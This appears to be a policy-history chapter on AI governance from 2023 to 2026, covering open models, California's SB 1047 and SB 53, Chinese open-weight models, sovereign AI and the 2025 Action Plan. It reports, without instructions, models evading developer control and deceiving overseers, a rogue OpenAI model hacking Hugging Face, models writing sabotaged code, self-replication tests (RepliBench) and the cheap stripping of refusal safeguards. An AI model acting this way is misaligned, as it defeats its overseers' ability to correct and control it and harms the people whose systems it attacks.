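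The White House chose to promote open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, a program for American dominance in AI. It said they had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. It promised to create a "supportive environment" for them, in part by helping start-ups and academics get computing power, and left the choice between open and closed release to developers. The plan's passage on open models contains no warning that safeguards can be removed or that a release cannot be undone, which had been the main concern about them in Biden's order 21 months earlier.

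Officials had adopted the claim about an American standard almost exactly as Meta had made it. DeepSeek gave them a reason to do so that did not depend on Meta. Once a Chinese company publishes a strong model, withholding an American one of similar ability prevents less misuse, so the marginal risk of releasing it is lower by NTIA's test. But that reasoning does not support publishing anything more capable than the best Chinese open model, and it can lead both countries to release increasingly capable models if each treats the other's latest release as its new baseline.

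### The fight over SB 1047

The open-source argument met a concrete safety proposal in California. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their developers would have had to:

- write and follow a safety plan, and hire an outside auditor to check compliance every year;
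- protect the weights from theft;
- keep the ability to shut down every copy under their control;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of them;
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill covered loss of control as well as misuse. Its critical harms included mass casualties from weapons, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure, and comparable harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A model acting without a user's request could count as a reportable incident if it raised the risk of such harm.

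Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose investments included Mistral, paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their legislators. The site warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. Meta, Google and the start-up incubator Y Combinator joined OpenAI in opposing the bill. Meta objected that the bill would discourage open release by making developers liable for what others did with their models.

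An independent voice could make the argument more persuasive. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, wrote in August that the bill would harm open-source development and academic research. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, cited Li when she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Li had long supported open research and may well have held the same view without the investment. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply with it.

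The open-source objection was partly right. Wiener had amended the bill so that the shutdown duty did not apply to copies outside the developer's control, but the bill still held developers responsible for cheaply modified versions of their models. If anyone could strip a dangerous model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars, a company that published it might be unable to claim it had taken reasonable care, which was the result supporters wanted. The bill would have affected few existing models, since Meta had trained even the largest version of Llama 3.1 with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. Small companies would have faced no direct duties, though they might have lost access to future free models from large ones.

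The objection that a legal duty would give China the lead was weaker. Meta, Google and OpenAI had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish safety frameworks and to stop developing models whose risks they could not reduce enough. If keeping those promises would give China the lead, the companies should not have made them. Opponents could fairly say that a legal duty, unlike a promise, brings lawsuits and delays, but these would have had to be severe to determine which country led.

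The legislature passed the bill in late August. On September 17, Governor Gavin Newsom told a conference organized by the software company Salesforce that he was worried about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He vetoed the bill twelve days later. His veto message does not mention open models or China. In it, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Google and Microsoft had made a similar argument in Europe.

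Newsom's veto is stronger evidence of displacement than anything in the European record. The legislature had approved binding duties that covered models acting outside human control, and he blocked them after an industry campaign whose open-source argument he had repeated in public. But he also had reasons of his own, since California depends on its technology companies for tax revenue, he had presidential ambitions, and he distrusted a threshold based on computing power. His stated reasons would also support wider regulation, which the industry did not want.

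### SB 53 and models that evade control

Newsom asked a group of experts, co-led by Li, to recommend a better approach. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

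SB 53 is more explicit about loss of control than SB 1047 was. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" in a way that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also consider whether models they use internally might circumvent oversight. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count as a critical safety incident even if nobody has been hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

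SB 53 omits most of what the open-source campaign had attacked. It does not require an outside audit or a shutdown capability, and it does not oblige a developer to hold back a dangerous model, so a company that has published its framework can still release its weights. The duty to report deception is also less useful for open models, since the developer may never see what a downloaded copy does.

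In California, the industry's arguments affected the remedy more than the agenda. Loss of control was back on the agenda within a year, in clearer language, but the duty to prevent harm became a duty to disclose plans and incidents.

### When the popular open models were Chinese

By 2026, American companies were building products on Chinese AI models. Airbnb used customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in customer support, including an assistant that handled about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Anysphere had built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified the underlying model. The News reported that a commission that advises Congress on China had concluded that open release gave Chinese firms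 a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage" despite their shortage of chips.

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) used the two companies and the delivery platform DoorDash as case studies in a joint investigation, and reported the results on November 20, 2026. The committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They argued that a model would be harder to remove because companies can modify it, rename it and build it into other products.

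The 2023 worry about safeguards had also returned, this time about China. The chairs reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US export restrictions, could build complete cyberattacks on its own. An American developer judged it about as capable at this as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, it cost about $4,400 to cut the Zhipu model's refusal rate for harmful requests from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

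The Republicans' main remedy was more American open models. They called for an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also urged Trump to give American developers of open models access to federal computing power and to have agencies use their products (The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). Congress had already advanced a bill in September to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*).

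American models would reduce dependence on Beijing and the risk of deliberate sabotage, but they would not solve the problem of stripped safeguards, since an American model with Zhipu's abilities would be just as easy to modify. American models can also raise concerns about dependence. The chairs warned that new Chinese licenses make some large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, but Meta's Llama license had contained a similar condition since 2023.

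The report's five findings concern widespread use, price, copying of American models, Beijing's strategy and growing security risks, but not loss of control. The finding on security risks comes closest, because the committees found that Chinese models might behave in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". For example, some wrote less secure code when a prompt touched on politically sensitive topics. This is sabotage if the developers intended it, and otherwise a form of misalignment that could occur in any country's models. The chairs were interested in the possibility of sabotage, and described models as carrying the priorities of developers who answer to Beijing.

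The result suited American makers of open models, including Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines. But the committees also wanted to punish Chinese developers for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Zuckerberg had defended the practice in August, arguing that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. On this point the chairs sided with the closed laboratories whose models the Chinese companies had copied. The copying also gives some support to Zuckerberg's 2024 argument, since keeping the models' weights private had not stopped their abilities from spreading.

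### What Meta releases now

Meta itself had become more selective about open releases. The safety framework it published in February 2025 set limits for cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not for loss of control. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as it pursued superintelligence. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) describes a pivot over the following year, after the Llama models had disappointed Silicon Valley.

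In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model with a permissive license (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). It is much smaller than the leading models and can run on a personal computer. Meta promised more open models, and Zuckerberg asked the US government to lower barriers to them so that American firms could compete with China (Reuters, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026).

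Zuckerberg's new essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, made safety depend even more on distribution. In it, he called the balance of power "the foundation of safety" and expressed surprise that so many AI developers talked of doom. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that he also warned against superintelligence controlled by a few people, companies or governments, or by "AI itself". Wide distribution is a remedy for concentrated human power, but if many copies of a model share the same misaligned tendency, giving them to billions of people does not create a balance of power.

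One incident in 2026 does support him. After a rogue OpenAI model hacked it, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model in its defense, because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. The open weights helped the company respond, though an attacker could have used them too.

Meta promised developers access to its stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2, but did not release it under the same open license. In 2024, Meta had published the weights of its best model.

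## 2023 to 2026: sovereign AI, from an earnings call to national budgets

A country that downloads an open model still needs chips to run it, and Nvidia sells most of those chips. From late 2023, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told governments that every country should have its own AI, an idea he called sovereign AI. Governments have since put the phrase into strategies and budgets worth billions. But the idea is older than Nvidia's sales campaign, and at first it had little to do with buying chips.

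### From control over data to ownership of computing

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this history. From 1998, Indigenous nations in Canada challenged the federal government's authority by claiming the right to own and control data about themselves. In 2010, the Chinese government claimed sovereignty over the internet within its borders. Both claims concerned who may hold data and whose rules apply to it.

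European governments had a similar worry about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the data is stored abroad. In 2020, France and Germany presented Gaia-X, a project to set common standards for cloud services so that customers could keep their data under European law. According to *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025), a survey of national programs, the term "sovereign AI" became prominent around the same time, mainly in European discussions of digital sovereignty and data protection.

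Nvidia gave the term a much larger audience on its quarterly earnings call on November 21, 2023. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told investors that countries were beginning to recognize the need for their own AI infrastructure, and that supplying it would be worth billions of dollars over the next few years. Technology executives had called for sovereign AI before Huang did. SiliconANGLE's *The rising tide of sovereign AI* (2024) gives IBM as an earlier example, though IBM did not sell the chips that were in such demand.

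On the same call, Kress warned that sales to China would fall sharply because Washington had tightened its export controls in October. China and the other affected countries had recently provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue. Governments elsewhere could help replace those customers, although at the time Nvidia could sell about as many advanced chips as its suppliers could make. The Economist's *Nvidia's lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments* suggests a longer-term motive. Unlike Nvidia's biggest customers (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft), governments were not designing their own chips.

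In February 2024, Huang presented the idea at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. According to Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, on the company's blog, he said every country needs to "own the production of their own intelligence". Omar Al Olama, the Emirati minister for AI, asked what Huang would do if he led a developing nation. Huang recommended building infrastructure and using the country's language and data to create its own large language model. "It's not that costly, it is also not that hard," he said. On the same day, a subsidiary of Dubai's electricity and water utility agreed to build a data center with Nvidia.

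Nvidia's explainer from about that time, *What Is Sovereign AI?* (Lee), defined the term as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Under the older European idea, a government could be sovereign by passing a law on where companies may store data or by winning a court case, but under Nvidia's definition it needed a data center. Privacy, local law and national culture were still part of the argument, but they had become reasons to buy computing capacity.

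### What governments bought

In February 2025, the European Commission launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, most of it from private investors. It included a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories", computing centers with more than 100,000 advanced processors each. By the summer, the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest covering 60 possible sites in 16 countries, according to Dale. A smaller program from December 2024 had set aside €1.5 billion for seven ordinary "AI factories", split evenly between the EU and member states.

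Huang had been calling data centers "AI factories" since at least 2022, and the Commission adopted the term in January 2024, evidently from Nvidia. But the EU and its members had been buying supercomputers together since 2018, and they might have built large AI centers anyway under another name.

Britain's version began with the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government. Clifford recommended expanding public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. He also proposed a unit, UK Sovereign AI, to work with private companies to increase the country's stake in frontier AI. That purpose draws as much on the idea of national champions as on Nvidia's idea of sovereign AI. In June 2025, the government promised the unit up to £500 million.

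That same month, Huang told an audience in London that the world envied Britain for its AI researchers, but that it was also the largest AI ecosystem without its own infrastructure. Dale calls the criticism "somewhat self-serving", since most of any new British data centers would be filled with Nvidia's chips. The government committed £1 billion to AI computing at about the same time, but Clifford had recommended the expansion five months earlier, so Huang was at most encouraging a decision that ministers had largely made.

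The largest orders came from the Gulf. Saudi Arabia founded a state company, Humain, in May 2025 and planned to buy several hundred thousand of Nvidia's best chips over five years. The United Arab Emirates reached a preliminary agreement to import 500,000 a year. Only a fifth of these would go to G42, the leading Emirati AI company, and the rest would go to American companies operating data centers in the country.

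In May 2025, Malaysia announced that its national AI system would run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. According to Dale, it quickly retracted the plan under American pressure.

Japan's program is more recent. In July 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it and a company called Noetra would build a center with 27,500 Nvidia Rubin processors and 140 megawatts of capacity, with support from Japan's economy ministry. The center is meant to develop open models for robots, factories and other industrial uses. Nvidia called it the world's first national AI infrastructure, though a few weeks earlier it had written about national AI systems in Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Vietnam.

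These programs have been good for Nvidia. In August 2025, it expected more than $20 billion in sovereign AI revenue for the fiscal year, and it later reported more than $30 billion, over three times the previous year's figure. Nvidia (2026) put total revenue for the year at $215.9 billion, so sovereign customers provided about 14 percent. Nvidia decides which sales count as sovereign, and some of the buyers are private companies, so the figure does not measure government spending.

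### Other companies selling sovereignty

OpenAI entered the market in May 2025 with OpenAI for Countries, which offered to help governments build data centers in their own countries, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and needs, and set up funds for local start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's program of giant data centers, and so help extend what the company called American-led AI leadership. OpenAI presented the offer as democratic AI, in contrast to authoritarian versions. The program therefore let governments seek sovereignty in AI while supporting the United States in its race with China.

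The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. OpenAI, G42, Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to build a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service for German public agencies. It would run on Microsoft technology in German data centers. The agencies' data would stay in Germany, but OpenAI would still own the model.

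Amazon and Microsoft sell "sovereign clouds" with local data centers and stricter control over who can see the data. These only partly address the original European worry. In June 2025, a senator asked Microsoft's legal director in France whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

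The vendors' interests also conflict. A government that buys its own chips and runs an open model on them is a customer for Nvidia but not for OpenAI. If it rents a closed model instead, it may never need a national computing center. All of these vendors can call their products sovereign because the word does not specify which parts of an AI system a country has to control.

### The comparison with oil

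Yew and colleagues compare this market with the Middle Eastern oil industry in the twentieth century. Before governments there nationalized their oil, American and European companies operated under concessions, contracts that gave them exclusive rights to find and produce oil in a given area. The host governments were legally sovereign, but foreign companies controlled the industry on which their economies depended. Yew and colleagues print two maps side by side: a 1942 map by the oil company Esso that shows oil as the key to victory, and a map of sovereign AI projects around the world from a 2024 Nvidia presentation.

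Yew and colleagues also use the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between four meanings of sovereignty: regulating what crosses the border, exercising effective authority at home, keeping outsiders out of a country's decisions, and winning recognition from other states. A national data center can help with all four, but it helps least with keeping outsiders out of a country's decisions when an outsider supplies the chips, the software and future versions of both. Yew and colleagues worry that companies selling sovereignty as a product also get to define it, and that the parts nobody can sell disappear from the discussion.

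Yew and colleagues acknowledge an obvious weakness in the comparison. Oil companies came to the Middle East to extract a resource that was already there, whereas AI companies bring the valuable resource with them. They reply that AI companies may also be extracting something, such as a country's data, and recommend that governments trace where their data goes and measure how much technology the vendors actually transfer.

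Another difference makes dependence on a chip vendor look worse than dependence on an oil company. When governments nationalized their oil, the wells stayed in place and could produce for decades. A government that seized a foreign-built AI center would own chips that become outdated within a few years, and the company it had expropriated might refuse to sell it new ones. It would still own working chips in the meantime, unlike a customer who rents a model over the internet.

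The Economist reaches a similar conclusion about dependence without the historical argument. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for commercially available AI chips in 2025, its only serious rival was also American, and two other American companies built most of the servers. National projects could protect data and give researchers better access, but American cloud companies could probably do both more cheaply. Kevin Xu, an investor the magazine quotes, feared that many projects would turn out "more like a palace than a factory".

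Foreign money creates a further problem. Mistral and a French government bank planned a large AI campus in France in a consortium with Nvidia and MGX, an Emirati state-owned investor. Dale observes that nearly all the large European projects take some funding from outside the EU, and that this undermines sovereignty if the investors control important decisions.

### The case for sovereignty

Countries still have good reason to want sovereign AI, because the leading models reflect their developers' data and judgments, which can conflict with a country's own. Yew and colleagues give the example of Dokdo, islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims. OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership as disputed, contrary to the South Korean government's position, and this encouraged Koreans to build their own models. Some people might prefer GPT-4's answer, but a government that uses AI in its schools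 has a reasonable interest in who decides such questions.

Small languages are a less political example, because global companies may have little reason to spend money on a language with few paying customers. SEA-LION, a model from Singapore's national AI program, has outperformed leading commercial models on Indonesian languages. Access to computing is a problem too. Nadia Carlsten, who runs Denmark's national AI supercomputer, told The Economist that small companies and research institutes are "always at the back of the line" for chips.

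The strongest reason for sovereign AI is that a foreign government can cut off access. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries, including EU members such as Poland, could import. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply, but Europeans had learned that Washington was willing to ration chips to its allies. Dale reports a growing fear in Brussels that Trump would use critical technologies as a weapon in disputes with Europe.

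In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable for nearly three weeks. Europeans who wanted technological independence now had a real example to cite instead of a hypothetical one. A hospital or ministry that had built a service on one of those models could lose that service overnight because of a decision its own government had no say in.

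The European Commission presented a technology sovereignty package the same month. The withdrawal strengthened the argument for the package, but the Commission had been working on its central proposals, a Cloud and AI Development Act and a new version of the EU's law on chip manufacturing, since 2025. In April of that year, it set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years.

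Anthropic keeps the weights of its models, so more European data centers would not by themselves have kept the models available. To be safe from a similar order, a country needs chips it already owns and a model it can run without the developer's permission. An open model or one from a domestic company such as Mistral would do, if it were good enough for the job. The vendors are therefore partly right that owning computing power matters. Nvidia chips a country already owned would have kept working in June, even if Washington could have blocked the next shipment.

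### Nvidia drops the word

At about this time, Nvidia changed the wording of its Dubai blog post. A copy from June 23, 2026 still has the original headline, "Every Country Needs Sovereign AI", but in a copy from August 22 the headline is "Every Country Needs AI". The later copy also replaces "sovereign AI" in the body with "AI adapted for each country", but keeps the explanation that this emphasizes a country's ownership of its data and the intelligence it produces.

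Nvidia revised its explainer in a similar way. *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities*, from the summer of 2026, reuses much of Lee's text without the word "sovereign". Lee had written that nations invest in infrastructure to "control their own data", which the new version changes to "protect and use their data". It also drops a remark that generative AI was challenging governance models. Nvidia kept the substance of its offer, still recommending locally owned data centers and models "subject only to local laws". Tarre (2026), in *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments*, described the result as a framework for national AI.

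Nvidia does not appear to have explained the change. The word "sovereign" may have become awkward for an American company whose government wanted the world to depend on American AI, especially after the Anthropic episode. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits a routine marketing rewrite. Nvidia did not remove the word everywhere. In late August, it still had a 2025 post online that advertised a "Sovereign AI Summit".

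Nvidia returned to the idea of ownership in December 2026, when it presented new open models in Washington with the slogan "own your own intelligence". *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the company wanted customers to run models locally at a time when the price of renting its chips in Asia was falling. By giving away models while still selling chips, Nvidia could now offer both things a country needs to keep using AI if an American developer withdraws its service.

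### What "control" means in these documents

Neither of Nvidia's two explainers mentions misalignment or loss of control. In the 2026 version, Nvidia calls for "responsible, trustworthy AI aligned to local policies as well as national goals", but safety researchers mean something different by alignment. A model could speak perfect Danish, store its data in Copenhagen and comply with every Danish law in testing, and still deceive the people who run it.

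The meaning of "control" has also changed. Tarre summarizes Nvidia's warning that countries risk losing control over data and AI policy unless they build local capacity. The danger in this account is that a foreign company or government will take control, and the remedy is to own the hardware. Owning the hardware helps much less if nobody controls the AI system. A minister who reads only the vendors' material could reasonably conclude that a national data center had solved the problem of control.

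Officials had other sources, and the government documents are more mixed. Clifford's plan for Britain recommended that the government keep supporting and expanding its AI safety institute, including its research on testing models. In the EU, the AI Act already applies to a company that trains a powerful model in a gigafactory and puts it on the market, so the Commission did not need to repeat the Act's duties on systemic risk in a plan for building data centers. OpenAI promised partner countries that it would keep improving its safety controls, but it would have promised any customer the same.

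Sovereign computing could make AI systems easier or harder to control. Authorities can inspect a data center on their own territory and order it to shut down a model. Public computers are also useful for safety research, and the British government gave its safety institute priority access to the national AI computing resource. On the other hand, if every country trains its own advanced models, there will be more developers to supervise and more governments with a financial stake in overlooking problems. Most national projects are still well behind the leading companies, so this is mainly a concern if they succeed.

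### Forty dollars to one

Canada's planned spending on sovereign computing and on AI safety is unusually easy to compare because the government announced both in its April 2024 budget, each over five years. It promised C$2 billion for computing, most of which became the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, and C$50 million to create an AI safety institute, or 40 times as much for computing as for safety.

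The ratio is large partly because advanced chips are expensive, while a testing institute mostly pays salaries. At C$200,000 a person, an institute with C$10 million a year could employ 50 people, more than the 36 who staffed the evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office in the summer of 2026. The computing budget could also support safety work. If Canada let safety researchers use 2.5 percent of the new computing, that share would be worth another C$50 million.

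It is also hard to argue that spending on computing displaced spending on safety, because Canada had no AI safety institute before the budget that funded the computing, and spending on both rose. Without the sovereignty program, ministers might have given the institute more, or they might have spent the C$2 billion on something unrelated, such as housing.

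## 2025: from safety to competition in Washington, London and the summits

Canada announced its AI safety institute in April 2024, following Britain, the United States and Japan. By June 2025, Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from their institutes' names. In the meantime, a new US president had revoked his predecessor's order on AI and asked for a plan to keep America dominant in AI.

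### From the revoked order to the G7

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, hours after his inauguration. In his platform, he had complained that the order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. The revocation ended the duty to report safety tests and the official definition of dangerous models, which had included models that could evade human control. Three days later, Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan.

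On February 11, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The summit was the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park, but the French hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit, and it produced investment pledges worth hundreds of billions. Vance also attacked European technology law and "ideological bias" in AI. Kraus interprets the complaint about bias as reflecting a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is a euphemism for left-wing social policy. If so, loss of control may have become a lower priority partly because it shares the "AI safety" label with subjects such as misinformation.

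The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's closing statement. British officials said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, so competition alone does not explain Britain's refusal.

In June, the G7 leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that, as Kraus notes, never uses the word "safety". They worried mainly about strain on power grids and about people and countries missing out on the technology. In 2023, the G7 had asked developers to watch for models that copy themselves, but that caution was a departure from its earlier documents. Kraus traces these back to 2016 and finds that the early ones mostly welcomed AI as a source of growth and treated risks as secondary. The 2025 statement did not cancel the 2023 code of conduct, and companies filed their first public reports under the code that spring.

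### What the institutes went on studying

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, three days after Vance's speech. The main examples in the announcement were all forms of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although it had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. On the day of the announcement, ministers also signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

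Britain dropped bias, a present harm, from the institute's work, but the institute kept working on loss of control. In April, its researchers published RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities a model would need to copy itself onto other computers, such as obtaining computing power and getting its own weights out of a company's systems. They found that the best models could already do many of the steps but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. In July, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside research on keeping advanced systems under control. Its backers included Canada's institute, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

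The change in the United States was greater. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The center kept its voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but it now had to defend the companies' interests abroad as well as test their models.

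Loss of control is harder to prioritize under a mandate limited to demonstrable risks, because the evidence for it is still disputed. CAISI's most prominent evaluation of 2025 compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on ability, cost, resistance to hijacking by attackers and repetition of Chinese government views. These comparisons are useful for judging a foreign product, but they do not show whether a model would try to evade its own operators.

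### What the companies asked for

In February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the action plan should contain. It published more than 10,000 comments, according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025), so a provision that matches one company's request may have had many other supporters.

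OpenAI's submission, written by its vice president of global affairs, Lehane (2025), mentions China more than 30 times by Transformer's count, including abbreviations for the country and its ruling party. Lehane invokes the rivalry with China in every proposal. He argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so each new law gives China an advantage. On copyright, he argued that Chinese developers will train on whatever they like, and that if American developers cannot, "the race for AI is effectively over".

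In 2023, Altman asked the Senate to require licenses for powerful models. By 2025, OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" partnership with the government, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute. Companies that joined would get protection from state rules on frontier models, such as those proposed in California's vetoed SB 1047.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) contains the most direct request to change priorities. The company complained that policymakers had long given "disproportionate attention to the risks" and too little to the harm misguided regulation can do. Meta mainly wanted the government to leave open models alone. In a passage that Platformer quotes, Meta called these models essential to winning the race against China.

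Anthropic (2025) also wrote of American dominance, but mostly to argue for testing models, protecting laboratories from spies and tightening chip controls. It came closer than OpenAI or Google to addressing loss of control, by asking for a study of the security measures needed to keep "sufficient control" over highly agentic models, which act with little supervision. Platformer's columnist, whose partner works at Anthropic, compared the company's approach to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. OpenAI's submission uses the word "safety" at least three times (the columnist counted one), but once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice in advice on promoting American interests abroad.

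The companies were following the administration as well as trying to influence it. OpenAI opened its submission with a quotation from Trump's January order, and Google quoted Vance's speech. Both texts were public weeks before the companies wrote to the White House, so the submissions cannot have caused the turn toward competition, though they may have influenced how officials carried it out. The officials who received them also knew the industry well. Michael Kratsios, who ran the science office, had been a managing director at Scale AI, though he had been chief technology officer in Trump's first term before that. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

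### Requests granted and refused

Trump presented the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025 at a summit hosted by the All-In podcast and the Hill & Valley Forum (Fox Business, *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, co-hosts the podcast, and the forum brings together technology investors and defense officials. AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), shows how many of the companies' requests had a counterpart in the Plan.

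| What companies requested | What the Plan contains |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wanted the government to test frontier models for national security risks. | CAISI will do this in partnership with developers. |
| OpenAI wanted officials to check foreign models for back doors and "malign influence". | CAISI will look for both in adversaries' systems. |
| Anthropic wanted intelligence agencies to make foreign AI development a top priority. | Agencies will "prioritize, collect, and distribute" intelligence on foreign frontier projects. |
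| OpenAI wanted exemptions from environmental review for AI infrastructure. | Agencies will create new exemptions for data centers. |
| Anthropic wanted to use federal property for data centers and power plants. | Agencies will make federal land available for both. |
| Google wanted diplomats to oppose foreign rules that hold back American AI. | Diplomats will "vigorously advocate" rules that promote innovation. |
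| Meta wanted no restrictions on open models. | The government will support open models and leave release decisions to developers. |
| OpenAI and Google wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. | Agencies will consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funds. |

The wording and substance on back doors both match closely. The companies got less than they wanted on state laws. Officials added that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, and Lehane acknowledged that fully overriding state laws would have required an act of Congress.

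Several requests failed or went unanswered:

- OpenAI, Google and Meta all wanted the government to support their claim that training on copyrighted work is legal fair use. The Plan does not mention copyright, though Trump said at the launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for everything their models learn from.
- OpenAI wanted to loosen Biden's rule on chip exports to most of the world but keep its basic structure, while Anthropic wanted to tighten parts of it. The administration had dropped the rule in May.
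- Anthropic wanted controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier restrictions. The administration blocked its sale in April, then reversed itself in July.
- Anthropic's target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 is missing, although the Plan supports faster construction.
- Google's requests for easier immigration for AI experts and for a rule that developers are not liable for their customers' misuse are missing too.
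- Meta wanted federal agencies to use open models wherever possible, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*. The Plan lets agencies choose among models without favoring open ones.

Companies did best where they agreed with one another and with the administration. On chips, they disagreed among themselves, and somebody had to lose.

### What the Plan contains on control

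The Plan devotes a section to "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Safety researchers use "control" to mean methods that prevent a system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Robustness is the ability to withstand inputs designed to make a system fail. The Plan states that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer or predict what it will do.

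They assigned the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, to lead a program on all three subjects with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. They also made these subjects a priority in the next national research plan and called for a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, "use control" and security vulnerabilities.

A separate section on evaluation calls rigorous tests "a critical tool" for measuring reliability. It recommends better measurement science, secure places to test systems and meetings at least twice a year between agencies and researchers. It also says regulators should "explore" using evaluations when they apply existing law. However, officials listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and new security vulnerabilities as the national security risks CAISI should test for, but not loss of control.

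They argued for studying control on competitive grounds, saying that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense and that the country would get more out of AI if it solved the problem. Research done for that reason could still help prevent loss of control, since a method for detecting hidden goals works regardless of why it was developed. But an agency that wants reliability so it can deploy a system may stop looking for problems once the system is reliable enough for the job.

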